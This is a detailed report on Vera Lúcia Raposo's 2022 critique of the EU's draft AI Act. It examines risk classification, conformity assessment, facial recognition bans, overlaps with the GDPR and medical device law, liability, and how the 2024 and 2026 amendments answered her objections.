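# Vera Lúcia Raposo's "Ex Machina" (2022) and its critique of the EU's draft AI Act

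## The 2021 proposal and Raposo's first response

In March 2022 the Portuguese law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo published *Ex machina*, a 22-page critique of the European Commission's proposal for an EU law on artificial intelligence. The Commission, the EU body that proposes legislation, had presented the proposal (the Draft Act) on 21 April 2021. Raposo called her article a "preliminary critical assessment", and it is fairly severe. She thinks the aims are laudable, but the rules seem to her incomplete and their scope doubtful. She also thinks they overlap with other EU laws and could reduce AI innovation in Europe. This report takes the article's argument from its abstract and the details from Raposo's shorter texts and talks, especially a blog post of May 2021.

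The Draft Act became law in amended form as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, dated 13 June 2024 according to EU Monitor's dossier *COM(2021)206*. Below, "AI Act" means the adopted law.

### A market law built on product safety

The Draft Act had 85 articles and nine annexes, according to *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), a post on the law blog Inside Global Tech. Euronews (2021) traced the work behind it to a group of experts that began in 2018.

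The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power to do so, and no treaty article gives it a general power over AI. In the *Explanatory Memorandum* that opens the proposal, the Commission relies chiefly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures to make the internal market work. Some member states were already considering their own AI rules. The Commission argues that if each went ahead, developers would face different requirements in different countries, and neither sellers nor professional users of AI would know which rules applied to them. It argues that one EU regulation, directly applicable everywhere, would remove both problems. Under Recital 1 of the Draft Act, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, AI goods and services therefore move freely across borders, and member states may not impose their own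 restrictions. A second treaty article, on personal data, supports only some special rules, notably the limits on police use of remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by comparing faces or other bodily features with a database).

In legal form, the proposal was a measure to let products circulate, though many people discuss it as a human rights instrument. It treated health, safety and fundamental rights as conditions that a product had to meet before reaching the market.

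The Commission took the mechanism for this from EU product-safety law, particularly the New Legislative Framework, a group of laws covering products such as toys, machinery and medical devices. Under these laws, the legislator sets general requirements and standards bodies write the technical detail. The manufacturer shows that the product conforms and puts the CE mark on it, and may then sell it throughout the EU. Public authorities mostly step in afterwards, by policing the market. Where AI serves as a safety component in one of these products, the Commission wanted the AI requirements checked within the product's existing procedure, to avoid duplication. Cars and aircraft fall under an older style of EU legislation, so the Draft Act would not apply to them directly. The EU would include the Act's requirements in later rules for those sectors.

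The Draft Act based developers' obligations on the risk their systems posed. The European Parliamentary Research Service explains in *Pyramid of risks* (2021) that AI can be opaque, complex, hungry for data and partly autonomous, which can harm rights and safety, but that the law should intervene only as far as the risk of a given use requires. The Commission's web page for the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) lists four levels of risk. The Draft Act banned uses whose risk the Commission judged unacceptable. A public authority could not, for example, score citizens on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in matters unconnected with that behaviour. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were legal if they met strict requirements. Some other systems only had to meet transparency requirements, such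 as a chatbot having to let people know they were dealing with a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters, faced no new obligations, though the Library of Congress (2021) noted that the Draft Act encouraged their providers to adopt codes of conduct and apply the high-risk requirements voluntarily.

Raposo counts three categories where the Commission's page has four, because she groups chatbots and spam filters together as low-risk AI. The difference doesn't matter, since the Commission also treats all systems below high risk as one group in the memorandum, with very limited transparency duties.

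### The path of a high-risk system

Most of the Draft Act concerned high-risk systems. A system counted as high-risk if it was a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needed an outside safety check under one of the EU laws listed in Annex II. An AI tool that reads medical scans could qualify this way. A system also counted as high-risk if its use was listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas, including biometric identification, education, employment, policing and the courts.

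A Lisbon company that develops software to rank job applicants and markets it under its own name would be a "provider" under the Draft Act. Its obligations would begin during development. A chart by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *AI Act* (2022), lists them by article number: a risk management system (Article 9), quality requirements for data (10), technical documentation (11), record-keeping (12), transparency (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). Among other things, the company would have to examine its training data for bias, make the system log its own operation, and ensure that a recruiter can understand a ranking well enough to overrule it. Article 17 adds a quality management system for the company as a whole.

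The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements before anyone sells or uses it. If the provider has followed harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, the system is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. Who carries out the assessment depends on the kind of system, and for hiring software it is the provider.

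The company then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and enters the system in a public EU database, which the Draft Act created for the stand-alone systems in Annex III. It can then sell the system in every member state. After the sale, it must monitor how the system performs, report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, and repeat the conformity assessment if it changes the system substantially. The employer who buys the software has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and watching for problems. The Draft Act's term for this professional user was "user", which the AI Act changed to "deployer".

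National market surveillance authorities would enforce these rules, with a European Artificial Intelligence Board above them. The Commission's memorandum places enforcement with the member states and describes the Board as part of a mechanism for cooperation, so Raposo seems to put it a little strongly when she calls the Board a supranational supervisory authority in her 2021 post.

### Raposo and her article

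Raposo came to AI through health law. She studied law at Coimbra and, according to her CV at Ciência Vitae, wrote her doctoral thesis there on reproductive rights and the legal status of the embryo in vitro. A University of Oslo biography says she also worked as counsel in the health law and privacy law departments of a Lisbon law firm. From 2014 to 2021 she taught at the University of Macau. The first articles on digital technology listed in NOVA School of Law's *Vera Lúcia Raposo* are about health care, covering electronic health records in 2015 and telemedicine in 2016. She later wrote about wearable devices for tracking infections during the pandemic, and then about facial recognition. In 2022 she led two projects at Coimbra, "A Legal Framework for AI" and another on AI and medical liability. She is now a professor of law and technology at NOVA, in Lisbon, and the school's vice-dean.

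A background in health law is useful preparation for reading the Draft Act. Medical devices and medicines reach the EU market through the same kind of system, with requirements, assessments and surveillance after sale. Health lawyers also work daily with sensitive data and with patients who want compensation.

*Ex machina* appeared online on 18 March 2022 in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology*, volume 30, issue 1, pages 88 to 109. The Draft Act was then eleven months old, and the European Parliament and the member states were still working on their amendments. Raposo's related work includes a 2021 piece in Portuguese on the proposal, "The Devil is in the Details", and a conference chapter published later in 2022, "Houston, We Have a Problem".

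### The blog post of May 2021

Raposo first made the argument in a post on the KSLR EU Law Blog at King's College London. NOVA School of Law lists the post under the main title "May I have some artificial intelligence with my human rights?" and dates it 21 May 2021, exactly a month after the Commission presented the Draft Act.

Raposo begins by approving of the Commission's aim to promote AI within a single digital market while protecting fundamental rights. "So far, so good," she writes, but she doubts that the text can achieve it. Her first response already makes most of the criticisms in the article's abstract, often in a sentence or two: the definition of AI will become outdated, the Draft Act has no procedure for correcting a wrong risk classification, people harmed by AI can barely obtain redress, and European developers will have to comply with several other EU laws at the same time.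 She sees compliance and trust as the proposal's core ideas and writes that innovation should have been the third. She finds innovation confined to a single chapter, whose best feature is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which a company can develop and test a system with a regulator's guidance.

The most distinctive part of the post compares the Draft Act with the Commission's White Paper on AI of 19 February 2020, the policy document that prepared the ground for it. Raposo thinks both share the regulatory idea of sorting AI by level of risk, but she finds the White Paper more "pro-technology". It had several sections on development and gave little detail on how AI might violate human rights. Some critics had accused the Commission of caring more in the White Paper about returns on investment in AI than about rights. Raposo thinks this accusation might be excessive, but she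 agrees about the emphasis. She calls the Draft Act friendlier to human rights and also more conservative, which she thinks could handicap Europe in global competition.

Facial recognition is her main example. An early draft of the White Paper had suggested a temporary ban on the technology in public spaces. The published version dropped the ban and recommended caution instead. Article 5 of the Draft Act then took a firmer line than the published White Paper, prohibiting the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions for certain searches, threats and crimes. Raposo notes that this still allowed many uses.

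Her comparison is fair as a description but seems to need two qualifications. First, the White Paper sorted AI into only two groups, high-risk and the rest, so the Draft Act's outright ban on some uses was a change of substance as well as tone. Second, the Commission explains in the memorandum that the White Paper had two aims, to promote the uptake of AI and to deal with its risks, and that the Draft Act was meant to carry out the second. Support for investment went mainly into a separate Coordinated Plan on AI, which the Commission released on the same day, so one would expect the Draft Act to say less about growth than the White Paper did. Still, *How the EU could improve its proposal to regulate the use of artificial intelligence*, an article by researchers from the Portuguese institute INESC on the news site Science|Business, also criticised the Draft Act for giving little attention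 to the White Paper's goal of AI excellence in Europe.

### Fines and outside assessors

Two statements in the post do not match the Draft Act. One is that the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's total worldwide annual turnover, "similarly to the GDPR clauses". Those are the top figures in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data, but Article 71 of the Draft Act had three ceilings. The limit was €30 million or 6% for prohibited practices and breaches of the data requirements in Article 10, €20 million or 4% for breaches of the other obligations, and €10 million or 2% for giving the authorities false or incomplete information. For companies the higher of the two amounts applied, so a firm with a turnover of €5 billion risked a fine of up to €300 million, compared with €200 million under Raposo's figure.

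Raposo was wrong to call the 4% fine the "maximum", though she may have had the ordinary case in mind. Lawyers at Taylor Wessing, in *Fines under the AI Act*, expected that fine, which covers breaches of obligations such as risk management and technical documentation, to matter by far the most in practice. The error doesn't weaken her argument, since she was warning about severe economic penalties and the real ones were more severe. Before adoption, the top fine rose to €35 million or 7% in Article 99 of the AI Act, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* reproduces, while the two lower ceilings came down.

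The other statement has larger consequences. Raposo writes that "a third party" undertakes the conformity assessment of high-risk systems. Under Article 43, this was true of only some of them. Products such as medical devices went through the procedure in their own sectoral law, which normally involves a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to do such checks. Biometric identification systems also needed a notified body, unless the provider had fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. In the other seven areas of Annex III, which include hiring, education and policing, the provider assessed its own system without outside review before sale. Banks' credit-scoring tools were an exception, because their assessment formed part of ordinary banking supervision. Raposo may have used the general phrase because, as a health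 lawyer, she regularly deals with notified bodies.

The phrase makes the Draft Act look both safer and more burdensome than it was. Self-assessment is cheaper than an outside audit, which somewhat weakens Raposo's concern about the burden on European developers. It also offers weaker protection. The INESC researchers called it a "relatively mild obligation" and predicted that providers would find ways to argue that they qualified for it.

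The point also affects Raposo's proposal for the EU database. She disliked that providers would register their own systems and suggested that neutral entities, such as the notified bodies, register all AI systems instead. But a notified body would never have seen the file on the Lisbon company's hiring software, so her proposal would have required a new step in the procedure and funding for it. By October 2022 her criticism was closer to the draft's text. According to the University of Oslo's summary of a talk she gave that month, she now argued that the conformity assessment had loopholes and might protect people less than its drafters had intended.

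## The criticism of the risk categories and the scope

Before any conformity assessment, a company had to work out whether its product was an AI system and, if so, whether it was high-risk. Raposo thought the Draft Act handled both steps badly.

### A definition meant to last

Article 3(1) of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) defined an AI system as software that used at least one technique listed in Annex I and could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people. The annex's three entries were machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data; logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems; and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission presented the definition as broad enough to cover future technology. Raposo disagreed in one sentence of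 her 2021 post, saying she expected the pace of technological change to make the definition outdated.

One could reply that Article 4, which her post does not mention, would have let the Commission amend the list of techniques by delegated act. Such an act is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. But the Commission could have added only techniques similar to those already listed, so a fundamentally new method might still have needed a new law.

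Other critics worried more about the definition's breadth. Ebers, Hoch and colleagues, writing for the Robotics & AI Law Society in 2021, thought it could cover almost any computer program. For example, a hospital's old statistical formula for predicting readmissions would have counted as AI under the third entry. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, warned that the law might pre-empt legitimate national policy on AI. If they are right, a wide definition could prevent member states from regulating even software on which the Act places no new obligations.

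The legislators dropped Annex I. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) compares the Council's draft of December 2022, which still referred to machine learning and logic-based approaches, with the Parliament's draft of June 2023, which named no techniques. The final Article 3(1), in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), covers a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, whether or not it adapts after deployment.

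This wording should stay current longer than a list, though it leaves developers to judge whether their program "infers". The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 divide the definition into seven elements and exclude some simple software, such as basic data processing and chess programs built on classical heuristics, but they offer no exhaustive list. If the hospital's formula is a logistic regression, it is still arguable whether it counts as an AI system.

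The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept the definition of AI but brought back a list of techniques for a narrower purpose. The new Annex XIV sorts AI systems by technology so that each notified body can state which ones it is competent to assess. The last entry covers emerging technologies that fit no other entry, including agentic AI, and the Commission can amend the list.

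Raposo was right that Annex I would not last, but it was unworkable for reasons other than technical change. Large language models, the main technical surprise of the following years, are a form of machine learning, so the annex's first entry would have covered them.

### Three tiers, possibly four

The abstract of *Ex machina* refers to "three (eventually four)" levels of risk. "Eventually" probably means "possibly" here, like the Portuguese *eventualmente*. Raposo seems to use the word the same way in her post, where she calls the Draft Act "eventually also more conservative" than the White Paper.

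Her hesitation is understandable, because the articles of the Draft Act did not number the tiers. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius count four by treating Title IX, on voluntary codes of conduct, as a minimal-risk tier. The tiers also overlapped. A chatbot that interviewed and scored job applicants would have had to meet the high-risk requirements and also tell applicants that they were talking to a machine.

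A more serious question is whether the tiers measure risk well. In October 2022 Raposo called the risk-based approach "imprecise", but the University of Oslo's summary of her talk gives no reasons. An objection by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence* could explain her criticism. They argue that the law can misjudge the size of a risk because its categories are fixed and based on broad fields of use, and they would assess specific scenarios instead. Under Annex III, for example, software that screens job applicants is high-risk whether it serves one bakery or half the employers in a country.

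With fixed categories, a company can read the list before it starts building, and an authority does not have to assess thousands of products one at a time. This criticism tends to omit those advantages. A finer scale would make the rules somewhat less predictable.

Ebers (2024), in *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence*, agrees that regulation should be based on risk but argues that important parts of the AI Act are not. Among other things, he objects that the Act sets its categories in advance and does not weigh a system's benefits against its risks. He thinks the Commission and national authorities can correct much of this through guidelines and delegated acts as they apply the law. Raposo was more pessimistic in 2022 and thought the EU might have created a new problem instead of a solution.

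The legislators have since conceded that the definition of "safety component" was imprecise. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. According to the recitals of the July 2026 regulation, the definition was not clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems qualified, and it risked making too many of them high-risk. Bertolini et al. had already called Article 6, the classification rule, an "unsolved riddle".

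Under the new text, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems used solely for convenience, performance or similar purposes do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. That exception may still leave the classification uncertain, since a provider must predict what happens when a convenience feature fails.

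### What follows from a wrong classification

Raposo notes that high-risk status depends on a system's purpose as well as its task. The purpose is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Face-matching software is high-risk if it is sold for finding people in a crowd but not if it is sold for unlocking phones, even though the code is much the same. The provider's own description therefore strongly affects its obligations. The researchers from INESC, writing in Science|Business, predicted that with some ingenuity providers would argue that their systems fell outside the high-risk definition.

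Raposo objects that the Draft Act did not clearly define the consequences of misclassifying a system and had no mechanism for correcting the mistake. A defender of the draft could answer that the law determined a system's risk category, whatever label the provider chose. If the Lisbon company from the previous section had sold its hiring software as low-risk, it would have been selling a non-compliant high-risk system, and the authorities could have ordered the software off the market and fined the company.

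This answer is correct but incomplete, because someone first had to notice the mistake. A company that thought its product was not high-risk had no duty to register it, or even to write down its reasons. Raposo's objection therefore seems sound. It is probably the most distinctive of her criticisms of the categories, because she asked for a procedure to deal with the evasion that the INESC researchers only foresaw.

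The need for one became greater during the negotiations. In the Draft Act, every system listed in Annex III was high-risk. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
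- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that only converts CVs into a common format could probably rely on the first condition. The Lisbon company's ranking software could not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Providers decide whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before sale, register the system in the EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that the provider was wrong, Article 80 requires it to evaluate the classification. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to make the system compliant by a deadline. Providers face a fine if they miss the deadline or if they misclassified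 the system to escape the requirements.

This procedure is close to the correction mechanism that Raposo wanted in 2021, though it deals mainly with a risk that the legislators had added. It covers only providers that invoke the exemption. A company that believes its product is outside Annex III makes no entry in the database, and the authorities must rely on their general powers over risky systems. Nor can a provider that has been too cautious use the procedure to have its system downgraded.

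In July 2026 the legislators kept the registration duty but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarize why their system is not high-risk or list the countries where it is available. They still have to state which condition they rely on, and authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but outside researchers and journalists will find it harder to spot a weak claim.

Article 25 of the AI Act also covers changes of purpose after sale. A company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The Draft Act applied a similar rule only to systems that were already high-risk, so it missed the more worrying case, in which a change of purpose makes a system high-risk.

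### Keeping the lists current

Raposo expected the EU to update the high-risk lists as technology developed. Article 7 of the Draft Act let the Commission add uses to Annex III by delegated act, but only within the annex's eight areas and only if the risk was at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The AI Act still limits additions to the annex's areas. It also lets the Commission modify or remove uses, and requires it to review the list every year. The Commission must consider every four years whether new areas are needed, but adding one requires ordinary legislation.

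Cabral, another critic of these rules, argued in 2025 that they are inadequate. Limiting the Commission to existing areas is easy to criticise. For example, a text-based companion chatbot for lonely adults appears to fit none of the eight, so the Commission could not make it high-risk by delegated act, however strong the evidence of harm. The best defence of the limit is that the EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential elements of a law, and the decision to regulate a new area of life is hard to call non-essential.

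The Commission cannot extend the list of prohibited practices by delegated act either. The legislators did extend it in July 2026, banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For providers, the bans also cover general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, a little over two years after the AI Act entered into force. Full legislation can evidently be passed reasonably quickly when the harm is notorious, though less visible harms may have to wait longer.

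### Manipulation and social scoring

Raposo's post passes quickly over three of the four prohibited practices in the Draft Act. She describes the two bans on manipulation as covering "dark patterns" (designs that trick people into choices) and "micro-targeting", but the bans were narrower than this suggests. The first applied only to subliminal techniques, and the second only to exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Both required likely physical or psychological harm, so they would not normally have covered a website that tricked customers into an expensive subscription.

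Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected mainly to this harm requirement. They pointed out that harm can build up gradually without any single serious event, and that few sellers would admit an intention to distort behaviour. They concluded that the bans added little to existing consumer law and might have little practical impact. They also asked why the ban on social scoring covered only public authorities, when a private company's refusal to provide an essential service can be just as damaging.

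The final AI Act addresses several of these points. Its ban on manipulation covers deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and applies to AI systems that distort behaviour even if nobody intended them to. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities now also protects people in a difficult social or economic situation. The harm must be significant, but it can be financial. The ban on social scoring extends to private companies.

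### Live facial recognition

Raposo gives far more attention to the fourth ban, on real-time remote biometric identification by the police. Suppose a company sells software that compares faces from a camera with a database, and four customers use it in places open to the public.

| Use | Draft Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Police, live in a street | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned, with three narrower exceptions |
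| Police, on recorded footage | Allowed as high-risk | Allowed as high-risk; a targeted search for a suspect generally needs authorisation |
| City transport operator, live, to find fare dodgers | Allowed as high-risk | Allowed as high-risk; the operator must first assess the effects on fundamental rights |
| Shop, live, to spot known shoplifters | Allowed as high-risk | Allowed as high-risk |

One of Raposo's two objections in the post concerns the exceptions for police. The Draft Act allowed live identification in searches for victims and in cases of imminent threat, but also for people suspected of any offence on the European arrest warrant list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. As she points out, that list includes terrorism and murder but also corruption, fraud and helping people enter a country illegally.

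The AI Act largely meets this objection. It has its own list of 16 offences in Annex II, which omits those three, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. As in the Draft Act, police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority except in urgent cases, and a member state must first pass a law allowing such use.

Her other objection, which many critics shared, is that the ban left out recorded footage, places closed to the public, other public bodies and private companies. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complained that the draft banned only live identification and only by police, according to Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally*. These gaps remain in the AI Act. The Act also bans everyone from building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage, but neither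 the transport operator nor the shop needs such a database.

The reply is that other law already restricts these uses. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* explains that the GDPR prohibits the processing of biometric data, with specific exceptions, and applies to companies and to all public authorities except the police. The shop would have to qualify for an exception, which is difficult when it scans every customer's face to catch a few thieves. A separate directive allows the police to process such data where strictly necessary. The recorded-footage gap is therefore the most important of the four in practice.

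The AI Act narrows that gap. Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect must request authorisation within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification from facts directly linked to the offence. They may not use the software in an untargeted way. These rules are among the high-risk duties, which do not apply until December 2027. Much will also depend on the line between live and recorded footage. The definition quoted in *Between prohibited risks and high risks* counts limited short delays as "real-time", so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment, but it does not specify a number of minutes.

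In a separate article, *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Law Enforcement in Europe*, Raposo (2023) defends the technology as a potentially important tool against crime and suggests that the Draft Act may have been excessively cautious. Her list of gaps is therefore not a call for a wider ban. She wants a specific law, preferably national, setting out when police may use facial recognition. It would limit use to particularly serious crimes and normally to people whom the police already suspect. It would also require a human to confirm every match and limit how long images are kept.

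The article also criticises the Draft Act for placing most of its requirements on developers and importers, while the police, as users, had little more than product-safety duties. This is a good criticism, which the post omits, and the imbalance follows from the draft's origin in product law. In the final AI Act, the authorisation rule and the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights apply to the police as deployers.

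Raposo's own limits are sometimes looser than the law's. She would exclude minor offences but allow facial recognition to find people who break a COVID-19 isolation order where that is a crime, although this offence is not among the 16 listed in Annex II. Her restriction to suspects is also hard to apply to live cameras. Even if police limit the list of wanted faces to suspects, the software must scan every passer-by to find them.

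### Models without a single purpose

Neither the Draft Act nor Raposo's post deals with general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius came close to the issue in 2021, when they warned that sellers could avoid the ban on manipulation by offering general-purpose systems for customers to reconfigure. The high-risk category had the same problem, because a model that can write poems, summarise medical records and rank job applicants has no single intended purpose. Its developer could therefore leave the high-risk duties to whoever built a product on it.

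The AI Act therefore regulates these models separately, in Articles 51 to 56. Each provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing for dangerous behaviour, reducing the risks they find and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold the Commission can change by delegated act. The obligations have applied since August 2025.

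Raposo predicted that the definition of AI would become outdated, but the classification by intended purpose did instead, which she had described in 2021 without objecting to it. That classification could not accommodate these models, although the definition would have covered them from the start.

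## The criticism of overlapping laws, weak redress and the cost to innovation

A company that knew its system was high-risk still had to work out which other EU laws applied. In her 2021 post, Raposo names four that could also apply alongside the Draft Act: the GDPR, the Medical Devices Regulation, the regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices (such as laboratory tests) and the proposed Data Governance Act. She does not work through a case, but medical software is a good one because the Draft Act, the GDPR and the Medical Devices Regulation all apply to it.

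### One program under three laws

Suppose a company develops software that looks for early lung cancer in CT scans, and trains it on patient records from Portuguese hospitals. The Draft Act classed such software as high-risk because software that supports a diagnosis is a medical device and normally needs a notified body's approval. The scans are health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other personal data.

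| Task | Draft Act | Medical Devices Regulation | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Developer runs a risk management system | Developer runs a risk management system | Hospital assesses the impact on patients' data |
| Paperwork | Technical documentation, quality management | Technical documentation, quality management | Records of data processing |
| Data | Representative, complete and free of errors | Enough clinical evidence | No more than necessary |
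| After sale | Automatic logs, monitoring | Monitoring, incident reports | Deletion of data no longer needed |

The first two columns largely repeat each other. The Draft Act accounted for this overlap by providing a single conformity procedure and letting the company keep a single set of technical documents. The company would have had to report an incident separately under the Draft Act only if the incident breached laws protecting fundamental rights. Extending its existing files would still have taken work, but less than starting again.

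The conflicts are mostly with the GDPR. If the software performs badly on scans of women, the developer needs more such scans, and therefore more health data. Bogucki, Engler and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Act and emerging EU digital acquis*, added that artificial patient data would protect privacy but might not be "free of errors", as the Draft Act required. They also thought the automatic logs could lead to systematic storage of personal data, and found it unclear how patients could have that data erased.

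The GDPR forbids only unnecessary data, so it arguably allows as much data as the law requires for a safe product. But the developer still needs a legal ground for using health data, and Recital 41 of the Draft Act said that a system's high-risk status did not supply one.

The AI Act of 2024 softened both rules. Data must be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and the minimum period for keeping logs applies unless data protection law requires otherwise. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has also allowed providers and deployers of any AI system to use sensitive data to find and correct bias under six conditions, one of which is that artificial or anonymised data would not be enough. The GDPR otherwise applies as before, so the cancer-detection company still needs a legal ground under it for training on patient records.

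### Two studies of the overlaps

Bogucki and colleagues, writing for the Brussels think tank CEPS, compared the Draft Act with 14 other EU laws and proposals. They used desk research, interviews and an expert workshop, and found 35 overlaps, gaps and inconsistencies, 14 of which concern the GDPR and the related directive on police data.

The total supports Raposo's view that the Draft Act fitted badly with other laws, but not necessarily her view that Europe would have too much law, because some of the 35 are gaps. For instance, the Medical Devices Regulation covers only software with a medical purpose, so an app that tracks medication can fall outside it. The European Parliament's health committee complained that the Draft Act was based on the opposite assumption. The study also cites the Commission's estimate that 5 to 10% of the AI market would be high-risk. Its authors thought that, by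 this measure, the Draft Act was far from over-regulating.

A later study for the European Parliament comes closer to Raposo's position. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) find that many of the duties are reasonable individually but together create duplicate or unclear requirements for the same company. They expect small European firms to suffer more than multinationals, which can absorb the cost.

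Their main example is the impact assessment. A public hospital that uses AI to rank emergency patients must assess the effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act, and often the effects on personal data under the GDPR. The two assessments have different procedures and supervisors. This duplication does not affect the cancer software, because the AI Act requires the fundamental rights assessment only for uses listed in Annex III. They recommend that authorities recognise one assessment for the purposes of the other.

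The legislators did something similar in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the hospital may copy or cross-refer to the relevant parts of its GDPR assessment. The regulation also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that the Act's duties can be reduced there. It takes machinery out of most of the Act and leaves AI in machines to machinery law. It does not do the same for medical devices, so the main relief for the cancer software depends on the Commission's decision.

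### Gaps in the checks before sale

In a talk in October 2022, Raposo mentioned loopholes in the conformity assessment, but the University of Oslo's summary does not list them. She probably meant self-assessment, which the Draft Act allowed for most uses in Annex III. Bogucki and colleagues thought outside certification would be more powerful, though potentially burdensome. In *Loopholes in EU AI Regulation*, Wachter similarly argues that the adopted law relies too much on companies certifying themselves.

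The legislators kept self-assessment in 2024, and the July 2026 regulation did not change this. Outside checks would have added to the burden Raposo warned about, and there might not have been enough assessors to carry them out. In September 2026 she wrote that notified bodies able to work under several EU laws at once were still scarce.

Another gap is that the Draft Act exempted systems already on sale until their design or purpose changed significantly. Bogucki and colleagues noted that this would exempt the online exam surveillance that spread during the pandemic. The exemption survives, and according to the 2026 regulation's recitals, one lawful sale before the high-risk rules apply is enough to cover later copies of the same model. The Lisbon company from the earlier sections could therefore sell its hiring software in 2027 and keep selling that version for years without a conformity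 assessment. Most software changes too often for this to last, but the rule gives companies a reason to delay major improvements.

The AI Act does not include Raposo's proposal that neutral bodies fill the EU database, and providers still register their own systems. The Act did add a requirement that public authorities register their use of most Annex III systems, though entries on policing and migration go into a non-public section.

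### Complaints and compensation

Raposo's strongest point about enforcement is that the Draft Act provided for fines, which go to the state, but no redress for the people harmed. If AI software missed a patient's tumour or wrongly rejected an applicant, that person would have to find out how the software worked and then sue under other laws. Bogucki and colleagues agreed that citizens lacked sufficient rights to complain, individually or collectively.

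The Commission responded that it would address liability in a separate law. Raposo knew this, and her post mentions a 2019 expert report, a 2020 Parliament resolution and the Commission's Coordinated Plan, all of which pointed to such a law. Whether the gap mattered therefore depended on the law that followed.

The AI Act itself gained two rights. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it owes the person no compensation. Article 86 gives people the right to have a deployer explain the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and the main elements of that decision. This right covers only uses in Annex III, so it would help the job applicant but not the cancer patient. It may also have little effect until December 2027, because the rules that define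 high-risk systems do not apply before then. The Act also allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions over breaches, as the European consumer group BEUC had asked.

The Commission proposed two directives on compensation in September 2022, six months after *Ex machina* appeared. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The member states and the Parliament never agreed on it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so later that year.

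The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. The patient must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

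The directive does not help the rejected applicant, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The applicant must rely on national law, including anti-discrimination law, or on the GDPR's right to compensation. The withdrawn directive might have helped. Raposo's criticism is therefore much weaker now for physical injury, but it still holds for most of the uses in Annex III.

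### Would the duties hurt European industry?

Raposo's boldest claim in the post is that AI in Europe will become "a scientific topic, not a real industry" if developers must satisfy so many laws at once. She calls this prediction "my guess". She also fears that an "innovation hole" will help competitors and that the EU may never catch up with China.

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission also estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, with another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is roughly 5 to 9% of the system's value. However, the estimate covers only the Draft Act's requirements, while Raposo was concerned about the combined effect of several laws.

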